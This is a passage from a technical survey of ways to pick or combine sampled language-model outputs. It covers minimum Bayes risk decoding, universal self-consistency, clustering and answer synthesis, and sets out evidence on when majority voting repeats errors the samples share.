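From English to German, only the two versions of BLEURT gave a statistically significant improvement over beam search. Translations chosen with chrF or YiSi had more errors than those from beam search. From German to English, all the scores were low and close together, so the choice of metric mattered much less.

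BLEURT v0.1 also picked translations that were roughly a thousand times less probable under the model than those from beam search, with an average log-probability of −18.7 compared with −11.5. Less probable translations can be better. In one of the paper's examples, beam search translated a German phrase word for word as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", while humans wrote "predictably" or "on cue", which had a far lower probability under the model.

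Automatic scores are harder to interpret, because MBR raises the score on whatever metric it uses as the utility. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) compared five utilities on one English–German test set with 256 samples. With COMET as the utility, COMET rose by 8.0 points and BLEU fell by 0.5. With BLEU as the utility, BLEU rose by 0.9 and COMET fell by 0.2. Each of the five metrics rose most when it was the utility, and part of that rise can come from exploiting the metric's errors rather than from better translation.

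Only chrF raised all six metrics that Soetedjo and colleagues measured. But Freitag and colleagues' translators had found no benefit from chrF, so agreement among automatic metrics is a weak substitute for human ratings.

The choice of utility seems to matter less for summaries. Bertsch and colleagues used ROUGE to measure how much generated summaries of news articles overlapped with human-written ones. Greedy decoding scored 44.0, and MBR scored 46.9 with ROUGE as the utility, 46.0 with BERTScore and 46.3 with BEER, a translation metric. An earlier experiment with the same model and data had found MBR with BEER worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues think their results differed because they sampled candidates at a lower temperature, and they conclude that the choice of candidates may matter more than the metric.

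### Two substitutions, two sources of error

MBR decoding would be ideal if the model's distribution matched the distribution of human responses and the utility measured true quality. Neither condition holds, and drawing more samples doesn't fix that.

If the model's responses share a fault, the one closest to the others will usually have it too. For example, if a model tends to write sentences that are too short, MBR will pick a typical short one (Jinnai, 2025, *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*). In open-ended writing, the typical response may also be bland.

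The utility can overrate a candidate, as any metric can. It can also be unreliable when the pseudo-reference is poor, since developers usually design metrics for comparison with good human references. Freitag and colleagues' second version of BLEURT was therefore trained on extra examples, including random pairs of sentences, so that it would give sensible scores to very bad translations.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues put these errors into a single bound in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025). Define regret as the expected utility, with human references, of the best possible output minus that of the output MBR selects. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

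$$\text{Regret} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36}{n}\sqrt{d \log d} + 2\,W(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{model}})$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embeddings behind the utility. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between texts, where a move between similar texts costs little.

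The two terms with $n$ come from random sampling and shrink as $n$ grows. The square-root term shrinks more slowly, so for large $n$, halving the sampling error takes about four times as many samples. The distance between the model and humans does not depend on $n$, and neither does the further term added by an imperfect utility. As in voting, extra samples reduce only the sampling error.

The bound is more informative about the rate of improvement than about actual accuracy. With embeddings of 768 dimensions, a common size, and 64 samples, the middle term alone is about 40, although regret cannot exceed 1. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the bound to be tight. Their proof also assumes that the utility is an inner product of two embeddings (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), which holds for BERTScore but not for COMET.

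They derive a similar bound for MAP decoding and show that the MBR bound is smaller once $n$ is large enough. This doesn't prove that MBR gives better results, because the true regret could be far below either bound. The MAP bound also measures lost probability rather than lost utility.

*Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) analyses the benefit of averaging by treating each pseudo-reference as an estimator of a candidate's quality. The squared error of the averaged estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their spread. Suppose the true quality is 0.6 and two pseudo-references give estimates of 0.4 and 0.8. Each has a squared error of 0.04, but their mean is 0.6 because the errors cancel. Varied samples help only as far as their errors differ, and making them more varied tends to make each one less accurate.

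### The cost of comparing every pair

With $N$ samples, MBR needs about $N^2$ comparisons, while best-of-N with a reward model needs $N$ scores. For 64 samples, that is 4,032 comparisons, excluding those between a response and itself, or half as many if the utility is the same in both directions. The comparisons are fast when the utility is word overlap, but with a large neural metric or an LLM judge they can take more compute than generating the responses.

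Several shortcuts reduce the number of comparisons. A system can drop candidates whose scores are clearly low, compare candidates with a few clusters of pseudo-references, or compare each candidate with the average embedding of all the pseudo-references. Jinnai cites an algorithm whose number of comparisons grows only as $N \log N$.

Using fewer pseudo-references is simpler still. Soetedjo and colleagues always used 256 candidates. With chrF as both utility and metric, the score was 50.4 with four pseudo-references, 52.2 with 32 and 52.5 with 256. Cutting the number of comparisons to an eighth therefore lowered the score by about 0.3 points.

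Generating fewer candidates also saves money, but the number needed varies by sentence. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) sampled 1,024 translations of each sentence. With one small translation model, 128 candidates were enough for about 60% of sentences to get at least 95% of the possible gain, while the rest kept improving with more. A model's uncertainty about each next token in its greedy translation predicted how much a sentence would gain in total, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 across four models, but only weakly predicted how many candidates the sentence needed (0.13 to 0.23).

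The gains in that experiment were measured with COMET, which was also the utility, so they may overstate the improvement in quality. Jinnai recommends a rule that works without needing a prediction, which is to start with a few samples and keep doubling the number until the same response is chosen twice in a row.

### Changing the rule itself

*Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) weights each pseudo-reference by the probability the model assigns to it, rather than by how often it appears. This weighting made almost no difference in Soetedjo and colleagues' tests with 256 samples.

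Some utilities, such as BLEU, are asymmetric, so scoring A with B as the reference can give a different result from scoring B with A as the reference. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) computes the similarity in both directions, along with how similar the candidate and the pseudo-reference each are to the samples as a whole. Each of these four quantities has an adjustable weight, and ordinary MBR is one setting of the weights.

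The best weights depended much more on the utility than on the task. With BLEU or BERTScore, giving more influence to pseudo-references that resembled many candidates helped. The improvement in translation was small, though. Weights that Sakai and colleagues tuned on one year's English–German test set raised chrF on the next year's from 50.05 to 50.18.

Soetedjo and colleagues propose reducing noise in the comparisons before averaging them. They arrange the utilities in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, then use singular value decomposition to break the table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. They keep only the strongest patterns, assuming that these reflect real agreement and that the rest is mostly noise from the metric. They report higher scores on metrics other than the utility, but the method works much better with neural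 utilities than with word overlap.

Some variants build a new response instead of choosing one of the samples. If the responses are numbers and the loss is squared error, the mean has the lowest expected loss, and it may not match any of the samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) extends this idea to other structured outputs for which the best answer can be computed directly, and reports better results than picking the best sample. For grammar correction, *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) votes on each edit and combines the winning edits into a new sentence. Neither approach extends easily to free text, because nobody has a good way to average two free-text responses.

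### Recent results in speech recognition

Speech recognition was one of the first uses of MBR, but modern recognizers mostly use beam search. Jinnai compared the two methods on audiobook recordings with six models, four of them versions of OpenAI's Whisper. MBR used BLEU as its utility, and the table gives the share of words each method got wrong.

| Model | Best beam search | MBR, 4 samples | MBR, 8 samples |
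|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 6.7% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Whisper medium | 5.9% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3.5 | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| S2T small | 4.2% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| SeamlessM4T large | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

The four Whisper models improved with only four samples. With four or eight samples, the other two models did worse than their best beam search, so a small number of samples is not always enough.

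MBR also raised the error rate of Whisper large-v3 on noisy recordings of meetings, from 38.0% to 56.8%. The meetings included many utterances of a word or two, such as "yeah". Two different one-word transcripts have no overlap, so BLEU provides no basis for choosing between them. Jinnai found that the extra errors were concentrated in utterances of fewer than six words.

Jinnai also tested two methods that score each transcript separately with another model, as best-of-N does with a reward model. On 1,000 audiobook recordings, greedy decoding got 4.2% of words wrong and MBR with 64 samples got 3.3%. The two scoring methods got 7.3% and 4.3%. One of them uses a model whose training data came from recognizers of clearly different quality, so it may be poor at telling apart samples from the same recognizer. Always choosing the best of the 64 samples would have reduced the error rate to 1.3%,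 so MBR achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over greedy decoding.

The recognizer's distribution matters as much as the utility. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, tested a different type of recognizer, one that predicts each slice of the audio without regard to the words it has chosen for the other slices. MBR with the recognizer's own probabilities gave no significant improvement over greedy decoding, and neither did ten other ways of using its internal signals. Novosad then weighted each transcript by its plausibility under RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text. With 128 candidates, the error rate on a held-out test set fell from 5.96% to 5.42%. RoBERTa was not trained to grade transcripts, but it is a second model, and it added information about ordinary English that the recognizer's probabilities lacked.

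## Asking the model to pick the most consistent response

Universal self-consistency (USC) has the language model itself read all the samples and pick the one that agrees best with the rest. Unlike voting, it doesn't need answers that a program can match, and unlike MBR decoding, it doesn't need a utility function. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*.

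1. Sample several responses, as for a vote. Chen and colleagues usually drew eight.
2. Copy the question and all the responses into one prompt, and number the responses.
3. Add an instruction to evaluate the responses, choose the most consistent one by majority consensus, and begin the reply with its number.
4. Read the number and return that response unchanged.

The prompt doesn't define "consistent", so the meaning can vary with the task. For a mathematics problem, it usually means the same final answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question was where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. Every response listed a different set of countries, so an exact-match vote would have been a tie. The model chose the list whose countries appeared most often in the other responses.

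Researchers still use the method. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) shortens the instruction to a sentence or two and uses the choice as a training signal, giving the selected response a reward of 1 and the others 0.

### Why agreement should be easier to judge than correctness

Language models often misjudge whether an answer is right, especially on reasoning problems. Judging whether answers agree looks easier, because even a reader who can't solve the fence problem can see that three of the five solutions give 6 as the answer.

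Chen and colleagues support this by showing that USC's choice matched the majority vote more often than it was correct. This is weaker evidence than it seems because when most samples agree, even a random pick usually belongs to the majority. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, tested USC with ten samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, USC picked a response with the most common answer 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a random pick.

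### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The table shows some of their results with eight samples. The last column is the score from always choosing the best of the eight.

| Task | Model | Greedy | Random sample | Vote | USC | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| MATH | PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
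| Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | GPT-3.5 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| Notebook code (ARCADE) | GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| Report summaries (ROUGE-1) | PaLM 2-L | 38.8 | 38.5 | – | 40.2 | 46.1 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | 62.9 | – | 67.7 | 93.8 |

USC scored within about half a point of voting where voting was possible. For code, voting required running every program and counting matching outputs, while USC used only the program text. On summaries and open questions, where voting isn't possible, USC beat both greedy decoding and a random sample. It still scored far below the best of the eight samples, especially on truthfulness.

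Chen and colleagues also tried asking the model to pick the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one. ROUGE-1 rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on government reports and from 31.7 to 33.0 on television transcripts. Choosing by detail suits summaries of long documents, but it no longer tests for agreement, and a preference for detail is close to the preference for length that causes problems in reward models.

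### Where it breaks down

All the samples have to fit in one prompt. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) could fit at most 16 samples from Llama 3.1 8B and 8 from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The model replies in a few words but has to process every response again. Oh and Lee found that, with ten samples, this added 7% to 18% to the running time and roughly 8% to 20% to memory use.

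Accuracy can fall well before the prompt reaches its maximum length. As Chen and colleagues added samples, USC kept improving on TruthfulQA and database queries, stopped improving after five samples on television transcripts, and got worse on GSM8K at 16. It also agreed with the majority vote less often at 16 samples than at 8. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with long prompts and miscounts.

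Ontalvilla and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a random sample scored 66.0%, while USC scored 70.0% with 8 samples and 67.5% with 128. On MATH-500 with 16 samples, USC scored 60.0% and a majority vote scored 67.3%.

Weaker models are worse at recognizing agreement. The table gives Oh and Lee's results with ten samples. The accuracy figures are averages over six short-answer benchmarks, and the last two rows show how often the chosen response on MATH had the most common answer.

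| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one sample | 64.3% | 74.0% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, majority vote | 72.2% | 77.1% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy, USC | 67.7% | 75.4% | 82.5% |
| In the majority, random pick | 64.2% | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| In the majority, USC | 72.2% | 89.4% | 91.1% |

USC achieved less than half of voting's gain with the two smaller models, but most of it with the 70B model. Current frontier models are far stronger and would probably do even better.

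Small models also did badly at choosing summaries of news articles. Two studies, one by Oh and Lee and one by Ontalvilla and colleagues, found that USC with Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B chose summaries with lower ROUGE scores than a single random sample.

USC can be right when it picks a response outside the majority. With four samples from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, USC scored 88.3% and a majority vote 86.4%. Oh and Lee attribute such cases to the model's own reasoning about which response is right. USC therefore selects partly for quality, even though the prompt asks for the most consistent response.

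The order of the responses may also matter. Chen and colleagues shuffled them five times and found that PaLM 2-L's average accuracy on GSM8K varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Its choices on individual questions could still have changed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the position of the right answer greatly affected the accuracy of a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on four-option questions. The effect was much weaker in larger models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it in almost all of them. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' choices shifted toward the start of the list as the number of options grew.

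A preference for early positions should do limited harm in USC. The samples are independent draws from one model, so the first is no better or worse on average than the last. The preference makes the choice more random, which loses some of the benefit of sampling but doesn't favour any particular kind of response.

USC also gives no measure of confidence. A vote of nine to one is a stronger signal than a vote of four to three, but USC returns only the index of the response it selects.

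### Clustering responses by meaning

Another way to find agreement in free text is to turn each response into an embedding and cluster the embeddings. Ontalvilla and colleagues compute the embeddings with a separate model and repeatedly merge the closest clusters. They keep the grouping with the best-separated clusters, then return the response nearest the centre of the largest cluster. The method has no context limit, since the embedding model reads one response at a time.

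Clustering improved more steadily than USC as samples were added, but needed more of them. On HumanEval with Llama 3.1 8B, it took 64 samples to reach the 70.0% that USC reached with 8. On news summaries, clustering beat a random sample by less than one ROUGE point.

A simpler version skips the clusters and returns the response nearest the centre of the whole set. This is nearly the same as MBR decoding. If every embedding $e_i$ has length 1 and $\bar{e}$ is their average, then

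$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} e_i \cdot e_j = e_i \cdot \bar{e}$$

so the response with the highest average similarity to the others is also the one best aligned with the centre. Ontalvilla and colleagues conclude that clustering adds little to this. That is true of their MATH-500 results for Llama, where both versions scored 63.9% with 256 samples. For Qwen3-8B, however, clustering scored 89.9% and the simpler version 85.3%, less than a point above a random sample.

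The main weakness of general-purpose embeddings is that they reflect topic and wording as well as conclusions. Two solutions to the fence problem can be almost identical but end in different answers, 6 and 7. With 256 samples from Llama on MATH-500, clustering whole responses scored 63.9%, clustering only the extracted answers scored 69.2%, and an ordinary vote scored 71.9%.

Oh and Lee train embeddings to reflect each response's conclusion. They append six special tokens to each response and average the model's internal states at those positions to get its embedding. Training adjusts only the six tokens, so that embeddings are close together when responses share an answer and far apart when they don't. This requires knowing which responses agree, but not which are correct. The method then selects the response most similar to its closest neighbours.

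With Llama 3.1 8B, this picked a majority response on 94.3% of MATH questions, compared with 72.2% for USC. Its accuracy on short answers matched that of voting (72.3% against 72.2%), and it added less than 1% to the running time. On long answers it improved only slightly on USC (65.2% against 64.8%), so recognizing agreement was probably not the main obstacle there.

### Merging the parts that responses share

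The methods described so far all return one whole sample, including any errors and omissions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, instead ask the model to extract what the responses have in common and write a final response from it. They call this fine-grained self-consistency.

One of their examples is a news story about tennis player Andy Murray's wedding. The human summary said that he would marry in Dunblane on Saturday, that the couple had met at the US Open in 2005, and that they had confirmed their engagement the previous November. None of five sampled summaries mentioned the wedding, the meeting and the engagement together. The merged summary had all three but left out the day of the wedding, which three of the samples had included.

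Merging also helped with code. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 ended up with a correct program on HumanEval, grouped by how many of its five samples were correct.

| Correct samples | Random pick | USC | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 47.1% | 62.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 86.9% | 91.6% |

USC did worse than chance when only one program was right, which might be expected of a method that looks for agreement. Merging did better than chance in every row. Over the whole benchmark, it scored 74.5%, compared with 70.5% for USC and 71.5% for MBR decoding with BERTScore. The gain was smaller with GPT-4, where merging scored 87.1% and USC scored 86.1%. On GSM8K, merging was slightly worse than a majority vote with GPT-3.5 (81.0% against 82.0%) and better with GPT-4 (91.3% against 88.8%).

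The model still has to read the responses in one prompt, and GPT-4's accuracy fell when there were 16. Wang and colleagues therefore propose dropping the responses least similar to the others, then keeping one representative from each cluster. On HumanEval, this cut the number of responses in the prompt by 40% with no loss of accuracy.

*Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) builds a graph of where the responses overlap and diverge. In a biography, a detail that appears in only one response may be invented, so the graph can help in choosing which details to keep.

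### Writing a new answer from the samples

More recent methods ask the model for a better answer instead of focusing on what the responses have in common. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) gives the model its own samples as context and asks for an improved solution. It reports results at least as good as voting's on questions with checkable answers.

In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing a new answer from several samples does more than add one more sample. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, rewriting a single sample raised accuracy from 79% to 80%. Writing an answer from eight samples gave 85%, while a majority vote gave 81%. The new answer differed from the majority's on 4.8% of questions and was right in 86% of those cases, which is enough to account for the four-point lead.

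They also tested health conversations, using a language model to grade each response against criteria written by physicians. Synthesis beat every selection method they tried, including asking the model to pick its own best response. These criteria reward a response for the points it covers, so one that combines points from eight others has an advantage. The gain over selection was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest of their three models, perhaps because it was worse at resolving disagreements.

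Some systems use a stronger model to write the final answer. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Making, not Taking, The Best-of-N*, prompt a strong multilingual model to combine the samples, and test this in 11 languages. Any gain may then come partly from the stronger model's knowledge.

Developers can also train a model to combine samples. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains one with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, including hard ones where the most common answer is wrong. This requires the same right-or-wrong labels as training an outcome reward model. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that trained aggregators still have to read all the samples in one long prompt.

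*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) works with small subsets of the samples instead. The model combines each subset into a new solution, and these solutions become the samples for the next round. After several rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was competitive with much larger reasoning models of the time, such as DeepSeek-R1.

### When the output is no longer one of the samples

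A selector's accuracy cannot exceed coverage, but a model that synthesizes a new answer from the samples can exceed it. Jayalath and colleagues found that about 1% of the new answers were correct when all eight samples were wrong. In one such case, the samples had made different arithmetic errors, and the model combined the correct steps from each. Most of the benefit of synthesis, however, comes from questions where a correct sample existed but the vote did not select it.

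The new answer also needs checking from scratch, because no other sample has reached it and steps that were sound in separate solutions may not fit together. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that a developer training a selector can mark every candidate in advance, while each synthesized answer needs a new check. This matters little when checking is easy. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, have a model write a program from several descriptions of a visual puzzle, then run it on the puzzle's worked examples, a kind of test that isn't available for medical advice.

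Synthesis takes more compute than USC, since the model writes a full response instead of a number. The answer can also show signs that it was combined from several candidates. *Thomson* (2026) tells the model not to mention the candidates, because otherwise phrases about combining the best of both responses turn up in the answer. It also has to stop the model from copying the candidates' formatting.

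Synthesizing a new answer from the samples may often be unnecessary. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* cites evidence that synthesized answers are often copies of one of the inputs, and finds that a model trained to select can do equally well.

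## When the samples agree on a wrong or bland answer

Voting, MBR decoding and universal self-consistency all favour the response that agrees most with the others, so they tend to repeat the mistakes the model usually makes.

### Independent samples with the same habits

Samples from one model on one prompt are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, which reflects what the model learned in training, including any errors. Agreement among the samples shows that the model assigns an answer high probability, but that answer can still be wrong.

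Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives the right answer 95% of the time, on 15 it gives one particular wrong answer 95% of the time, and on the other 25 its answers are scattered. With ten samples per question, all ten will agree on about 36 questions from the first group, about 9 from the second and almost none from the third. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 80% of the time, so agreement is useful evidence. But drawing more samples can't raise that 80%, because the first two groups produce the same pattern of votes.

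Matching answers are weaker evidence when they aren't independent. Some systems save computation by asking a model for its current answer at several points in a single chain of reasoning and stopping once the answers match. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The first answer to appear three times in a row was right only 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished chains. All three answers came from the same unfinished reasoning, so the match added little evidence, whereas separate samples at least start the problem afresh.

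### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy response and 15 random samples all give the same wrong answer. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions, using nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so a larger share of their errors were self-consistent.

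Tan and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy could reveal errors. This measure groups samples by meaning and is high when they are spread over many groups. Across four models, it distinguished right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, roughly chance or worse. This follows almost by definition, since samples that all mean the same thing have zero entropy whether they are right or wrong. Detectors based on token probabilities or hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors, but their performance dropped less. The cause of self-consistent errors is not settled, though common misconceptions in the training data are one candidate.

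*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement among samples predicts that the most common answer is correct, using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. The rank correlation was positive in every test but only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1's samples agreed the most. In 77% of its results on GPQA Diamond, at least four-fifths of the 50 samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the corresponding error rate was 28%.

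The samples may partly be agreeing on an option's position in the list rather than its content. According to Althoubi's account of the study, shuffling the options lowered the vote's accuracy from 50% to 29%.

The samples in Ding's study came from 53 members of a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts. In a smaller rerun with one fixed prompt, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but were no more accurate. GPT-4.1 is now an old model and doesn't produce the long chains of reasoning that current models do.

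### Reasoning makes the errors more alike

The Qwen3 models can run with their reasoning mode on or off, so Althoubi could compare a model with itself. The experiment used the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions and four other open models. Each model, in each mode, answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

The main measurement was the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this is

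$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In the fence example, the four wrong answers were 6, 6, 6 and 5, so $C = (3 \times 2)/(4 \times 3) = 0.5$. The table gives the average for each benchmark with reasoning off and then on. AMC is a school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions with ten options each.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Qwen3-32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
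| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The probability rose in all ten comparisons. This may be because a reasoning model solves more problems, so its remaining errors come from a harder set. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Several of these involved only 20 or 30 problems, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single figure.

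Reasoning makes errors more alike, which should make voting less useful. But it also leaves fewer problems on which a wrong answer can win the vote. With reasoning, the share of problems with fewer than half the samples right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting removed about the same share of the remaining errors on MATH-500 for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

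Althoubi also tested whether giving confident samples more weight would help, using seven weighting methods, eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode separately) and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

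With Qwen3-8B, the weight on the probability of the answer itself even changed sign. A high probability indicated a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on. A likely reason is that the chain of reasoning has already determined the answer, so the probability reflects only how strongly the reasoning points to it.

These results apply to votes of eight samples from open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Althoubi didn't test methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

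### Questions on which voting does harm

Bahuguna found that a vote over 64 samples is less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Chemistry had the highest rate for both models, at about two-thirds. On the worst question, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer by 47 percentage points.

These rates make voting look more harmful than it is. A model that guesses on four-option questions, leaning slightly toward a random option on each, would favour a wrong answer three-quarters of the time. A large vote would lower accuracy on those questions, yet average accuracy would stay near 25%. Llama-3-8B, which was right 27.3% of the time with one sample, is close to this case, as Bahuguna acknowledges. Qwen2.5-7B, at 34.2%, is better evidence.

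Using the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%. Some of that increase came from using the same samples to choose the number and to score the result, and Bahuguna estimates the realistic gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points. Without the answer key, neither of two easily computed signals recovered much of that gain.

The agreement test accepted the leading answer if at least six of eight samples gave it, and otherwise used the full vote of 64. Accuracy with Qwen was 36.8%, compared with 36.9% when always using 64 votes. The test saved computation, using an average of about 40 samples per question, but it didn't identify the questions on which voting does harm. Even when at least three-quarters of all the samples agreed, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's leading answers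 were slightly more accurate, at 30.4%, on the questions where its samples agreed least.

The entropy test averaged the model's uncertainty over all the tokens in a response. Qwen's responses averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter, so the test mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna then measured confidence at the answer letter alone. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter typically had odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option. Across all questions, 82% of correct samples passed a high confidence threshold, compared with 76% of incorrect ones. But a selector has to choose among samples for the same question, and within a question there was no detectable difference between correct and incorrect samples.

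Bahuguna found no explanation for why the agreement test failed, but guessing may be part of it. If a model always answers a share $K$ of four-option questions correctly and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)/4$. Althoubi applied this formula to Gemma-3-12B, which scored 38.6% on GPQA Diamond. The model would then answer about 18% of the questions without guessing, and more than half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so no signal based on that output could have an AUROC above about 0.74. Agreement scored 0.61, so guessing explains only some of the shortfall.

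It is less clear whether reasoning models are affected as much. Bahuguna tried to test three through commercial services, but one was unavailable and the others needed more output than the budget allowed. Althoubi's results on the same benchmark suggest they are affected less. With reasoning on, the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in fewer than half its samples fell from 47.0% to 33.9%.

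### Does wrong agreement exceed chance?

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the strong agreement on wrong answers could arise from independent draws, without the samples influencing one another. They collected several runs of 32 samples per question from open models and reused Ding's runs of 50 from the GPT-4.1 family. For each run in which a wrong answer won the most votes, they recorded that answer's share of the votes.

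They then simulated independent votes in two ways. The first spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong options. The second drew them in proportion to the model's preference for each wrong answer, estimated from the question's remaining runs. The table gives the wrong winner's approximate average share on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Real votes | Simulated with the model's preferences | Simulated with wrong votes spread evenly |
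|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 93% | 93% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 67% | 67% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 79% | 38% |

For the open models, simulating independent draws from lopsided preferences reproduces the real agreement among samples almost exactly. This held in all ten tests, five on GPQA Diamond and five on AIME. The match is expected because the software draws the samples independently. The simulation cannot show where the preferences come from.

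For the GPT-4.1 models, the estimated preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. However, each GPT-4.1 run could come from a different student's prompt, and a new prompt can change which wrong answer a model prefers. Letting the preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME. The difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models may therefore come from how the data were collected.

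### Stronger models

Results from two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, show both the value of agreement and its limits. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested them on questions from professional finance exams and questions about financial tables. Each question came in its original form and in altered versions, such as a rewording, a translation or a reordering of the options. About 91% of the answers were right.

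Answers that stayed largely the same across versions of a question were wrong 5.8% of the time, and less consistent answers were wrong 33.7% of the time. Consistency was a good sign of correctness, but nearly 90% of answers were consistent, so this group still contained 60% of the errors. For 78% of the errors in this group, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

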